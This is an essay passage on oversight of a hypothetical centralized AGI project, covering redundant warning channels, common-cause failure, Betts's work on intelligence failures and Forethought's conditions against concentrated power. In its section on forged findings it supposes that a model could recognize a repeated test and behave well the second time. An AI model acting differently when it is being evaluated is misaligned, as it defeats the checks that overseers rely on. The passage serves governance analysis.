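Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. It still expects them to help, because a leader acting alone couldn't remove all of them, and because many people would misuse power only if they had an easy opportunity. Similarly, probably few directors would break the law to save six weeks, but more might skip an assessment that no law required.

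### Why shared control matters more than the number of channels

Suppose a project has four channels for warnings, and each has a 50 percent chance of getting a warning to someone who can act on it. All the figures in this example are invented. If the channels work independently, all four fail one time in sixteen, so a warning gets through about 94 percent of the time.

Now suppose one official can close all four channels and does so 60 percent of the time. The channels stay open in the other 40 percent of cases, and a warning gets through in about 94 percent of those.

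| Arrangement | Chance that at least one warning arrives |
|---|---|
| Four independent channels | 94% |
| Four channels that one official can close | 37.5% |
| The same four, and a fifth that the official can also close | 38.75% |
| The same four, and a fifth outside the official's control | 68.75% |

Adding more channels under the same official could never raise the chance of a warning getting through above 40 percent. The outside channel alone would carry a warning half the time, more often than the other four combined.

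Splitting control among more officials also helps, even if the number of channels stays the same. If two officials each controlled two of the four channels, and each independently closed both of them 60 percent of the time, a warning would arrive 51 percent of the time. If four officials each controlled one channel and independently closed it equally often, a warning would arrive 59 percent of the time. The channels themselves are no more reliable, so the gain comes entirely from the officials acting independently, and it would disappear if the president gave them all the same order.

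Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define it as several failures with a shared cause and warn that it can undo the benefit of backup parts. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost all three of its hydraulic systems when debris from a failed engine cut through them, although its makers had thought a triple failure impossible. In its assessments of reactor faults, the NRC has found that much of the added risk often comes from a greater chance of common-cause failure.

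A shared cause of failure can make losing every safeguard at once far more likely. Suppose each of ten safety devices fails one time in a hundred. If they failed independently, the chance of all ten failing at once would be one in a hundred billion billion. If 1 percent of each device's failures came from a cause that disabled all ten, the chance would be about one in 10,000.

Adding people can cause other problems. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. He pointed to a shared cause of failure, guards who leave the work to one another, and managers who take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of these three mechanisms, including the shared cause.

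In an AGI project, an evaluator might stay quiet, assuming the outside reviewers will object, and the director might approve a riskier model because six separate bodies are watching it. Asking every evaluator for a private opinion before the vote would make it harder for them to leave objections to someone else.

Yellman (2006) defended redundancy, arguing that an article in the journal *Risk Analysis* had overstated its pitfalls. He also distinguished failures that trigger one another from failures with a common outside cause. Both could happen here. If the president dismissed one evaluator, others might become too frightened to write a dissent, and a White House order could close several channels at once. Job protection would help with the first problem, but the second would require a channel outside the president's control.

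### Betts and the inevitability of failure

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, would expect any such system to fail sooner or later. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that no reorganization can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms fade, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He thought the usual remedies, such as devil's advocates, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.

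The failures before September 11 and the Iraq war didn't change his mind. He wrote in a 2007 book that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures" (quoted in FAS, 2007). He also believed that failures happen more often among the officials who receive intelligence than among the people who produce it, according to *Enemies of Intelligence*, Dujmovic's (2007) review of the book for the CIA's journal.

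This is a serious problem for the arithmetic above, which counts a warning as a success once it arrives. If recipients ignored half the warnings, the 68.75 percent would fall to about 34 percent. The recent history of the Pentagon's testing office and the nuclear safety board also fits Betts's claim that reforms wither.

A binding board vote makes a warning harder to ignore, because a president who dismisses it can't approve the model alone. But board members can dismiss warnings too. Betts noted in 1978 that leaders without expertise struggle to judge between experts who disagree, which is a good reason to appoint board members who can assess a safety case themselves.

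*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) draws from Betts's work the paradox that accurate signals are always present before a major failure, yet such failures are inevitable. Investigators would find the six bad runs in an afternoon after a disaster, but the runs would be hard to spot beforehand among hundreds of other odd results, most of them harmless.

Betts thinks reform can help. The American Interest (2007) reports that he suggested protecting intelligence from political pressure with oversight bodies comparable to GAO and the Federal Reserve Board. But he opposed giving the director of national intelligence a fixed term, because a president needs to get on with that official. An AGI project could likewise have a director the president trusts and a separate head of evaluation whom the president can't easily remove.

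### What the historical cases can't show

Most of the historical cases became public because they ended badly or leaked, while sound secret assessments usually attract no attention. At Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's own physicists correctly calculated that an atomic explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. War Room, a publication of the US Army War College, notes in its introduction to an interview with Betts that intelligence successes far outnumber failures but get less notice.

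The cases that become public can greatly overstate how often leaders bend secret assessments. Suppose leaders bent 20 of 1,000 assessments, and the public learned of half the bent ones but only 1 percent of the sound ones. The public would then know of about 20 cases, and about half of those would be bent, although leaders bent only 2 percent of all the assessments.

So nobody could derive the invented 60 percent from the historical cases. If the official in the earlier example closed the channels only 5 percent of the time, a warning would get through at least one of the four channels 89 percent of the time. Adding a fifth channel under the same official would raise this to 92 percent, and adding one outside the official's control would raise it to about 95. The outside channel would still be better, but perhaps not by enough to justify a new agency.

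An average rate could also mislead, because leaders press hardest when they have the most at stake. A project might close its channels for only one model in twenty, but that could be the model for which a warning mattered most.

A successful assessment can look like a mistake. Betts's article describes analysts who predict an attack that the enemy then cancels because it has lost the advantage of surprise, so the analysts appear to have been wrong. A board that stopped a dangerous model would likewise have no disaster to cite as evidence if the director objected to the six lost weeks.

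### Delay, leaks and sabotage

The safeguards themselves would cause little of the delay in the invented case. Most could finish in the two weeks before the vote because they would run at the same time. The six weeks are for the evaluators' investigation, and whether it is worth the wait depends partly on the estimate of China's progress. If the Chinese laboratory were really only six weeks behind, the investigation could use up the entire lead.

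Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare for this by developing ways to verify an international agreement on AI, such as detecting undeclared training runs. If both governments recognized the danger, each could then pause without having to trust that the other had too. These methods would have to exist before the crisis, since nobody could develop them in two weeks.

Every extra channel also adds false alarms. If five independent channels each raised a false alarm about 5 percent of models, leaders would hear at least one for 23 percent of models. False alarms can lead people to dismiss a later warning that is correct. In May 1973 Israel's military command thought an attack was more likely than it did in October, when the attack came. According to an account that Betts cites, David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost so much credibility by being wrong in May that he couldn't persuade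 his colleagues when he was right in October. A project should therefore prefer two or three channels under separate control to a dozen under the same official.

If the finding leaked, the president would probably defend the model in public. That would make the next unfavourable finding harder to accept. The committees would not need to see the six code changes themselves, which could show a spy how to hide another change.

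An evaluator who worked for China, or who wanted to stop the project, could also invent the six runs. The inspector general could compare the report with the original logs, and a separate team could repeat all 200 runs. If the true rate were 3 percent, the team would have about a 0.2 percent chance of seeing no hidden changes. The check might take a few days, so the board could usually detect a forgery before the vote without ignoring an honest warning. But a model that had learned to recognize the test could invalidate the comparison by behaving well the second time.

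### Forethought's conditions for a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralizing development would be a mistake because it would concentrate power. If a government centralizes anyway, Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups sets out four conditions:

1. The government limits centralization where it can, for example by working with companies instead of nationalizing them and by letting several organizations sell access to the project's models.
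2. Several government bodies oversee the project, including congressional committees and courts, and ideally allied nations do too.
3. Formal rules govern how people may use the AI. They require it to follow the law, forbid its use for personal or party advantage, and share its most advanced abilities among several groups.
4. The project's senior officials check one another, so that no individual can decide too much alone.

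The table most supports oversight by several branches, because Congress is the one safeguard whose members the president can't dismiss. Courts are also independent of the president, but they are usually too slow. A judge took about eight months to rule on the inspectors general dismissed in January 2025, while the vote in the invented case was two weeks away. Congress could help by letting a court decide quickly whether the project had obeyed a simple rule, such as the one requiring four votes.

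An ally could provide the fifth channel in the arithmetic. British evaluators, for instance, would keep their jobs whatever an American president thought of their findings. But they would see only the models the president let them see, and Britain might approve an unsafe model to keep its access or ask for a delay to catch up.

Forethought's precedent is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against other countries without each other's consent. Britain consented to its use against Japan in July 1945. In 1946, Congress passed an atomic energy law that cut off most British access to American nuclear secrets. An ally is therefore a useful extra channel while the agreement lasts, but it is a poor substitute for Congress.

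Checks between senior officials would help against a director acting alone. If the head of evaluation controlled two channels and the head of security two others, the director would have to win over both. Judging by the arithmetic, this would help less than an outside channel, and the president could still replace both officials.

Formal rules help most against attempts to narrow the question, provided Congress writes them before anyone wants an exception. The invented case can't test the rule against using AI for party advantage, because its danger comes from the model, not from a person trying to seize power.

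The arithmetic supports limiting centralization more than the table does. *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the core difficulty of a centralized project is its single point of control. The essay considers one project that trains the best models and licenses them to many companies, and raises a concern about who would control the licences. Those companies would resemble extra channels under the same official, because the project could cut off any company that complained.

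Separate developers with their own models would be harder to silence, but they would compete with one another, and a government might have created a single project to end that competition.
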